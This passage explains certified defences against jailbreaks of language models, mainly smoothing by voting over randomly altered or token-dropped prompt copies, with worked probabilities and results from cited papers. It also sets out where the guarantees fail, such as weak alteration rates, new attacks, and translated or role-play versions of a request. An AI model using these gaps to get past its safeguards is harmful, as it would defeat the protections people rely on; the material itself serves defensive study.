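where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies from N. With 11 copies and an α of 80%, the defence holds 98.8% of the time. With an α of 30%, it holds only 7.8% of the time, so voting makes the model easier to break than using a single altered copy would.

The certificate therefore depends on how fragile the attack is. It assumes that a jailbreak always fails once at least k characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds and that success rates fell gradually as more characters changed. The paper replaces the assumption with a measured limit on how often an altered attack still works. This is more realistic, but a limit measured on known attacks may not hold for a new one.

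Another kind of certificate makes no assumption about how the attacker chooses the changes. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, remove random parts of the user's text while keeping the fixed instructions around it. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, each copy keeps 20 of them at random, and the model refuses every possible copy. If an attacker replaces r tokens, the share of copies that contain none of the replacements is

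C(100 − r, 20) / C(100, 20).

With three replacements, 50.8% of copies are unchanged, so the majority must still refuse. With four, the share falls to 40% and the guarantee no longer holds. Keeping only 5 tokens per copy would extend the guarantee to 12 replacements, but the model would then have to recognise a harmful request from five scattered tokens. Cheng and colleagues train the model to cope with such gaps. On Llama 3, their defence reduced the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2% while keeping 94.1% of the model's usefulness on harmless requests. The 1.2% is a test result, and the guarantee covers only changes within the proven limit.

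Newer smoothing methods can also protect models whose weights are secret. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) describes one that requires only sending prompts and reading the answers.

In the example with three replacements and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the certificate covers about 5 × 10^18 variants of one prompt. That is far more than anyone could test, but a tiny fraction of the about 10^450 possible prompts of 100 tokens. A translation or a role-play version of the same request usually changes far more than three tokens, so the certificate does not cover it.
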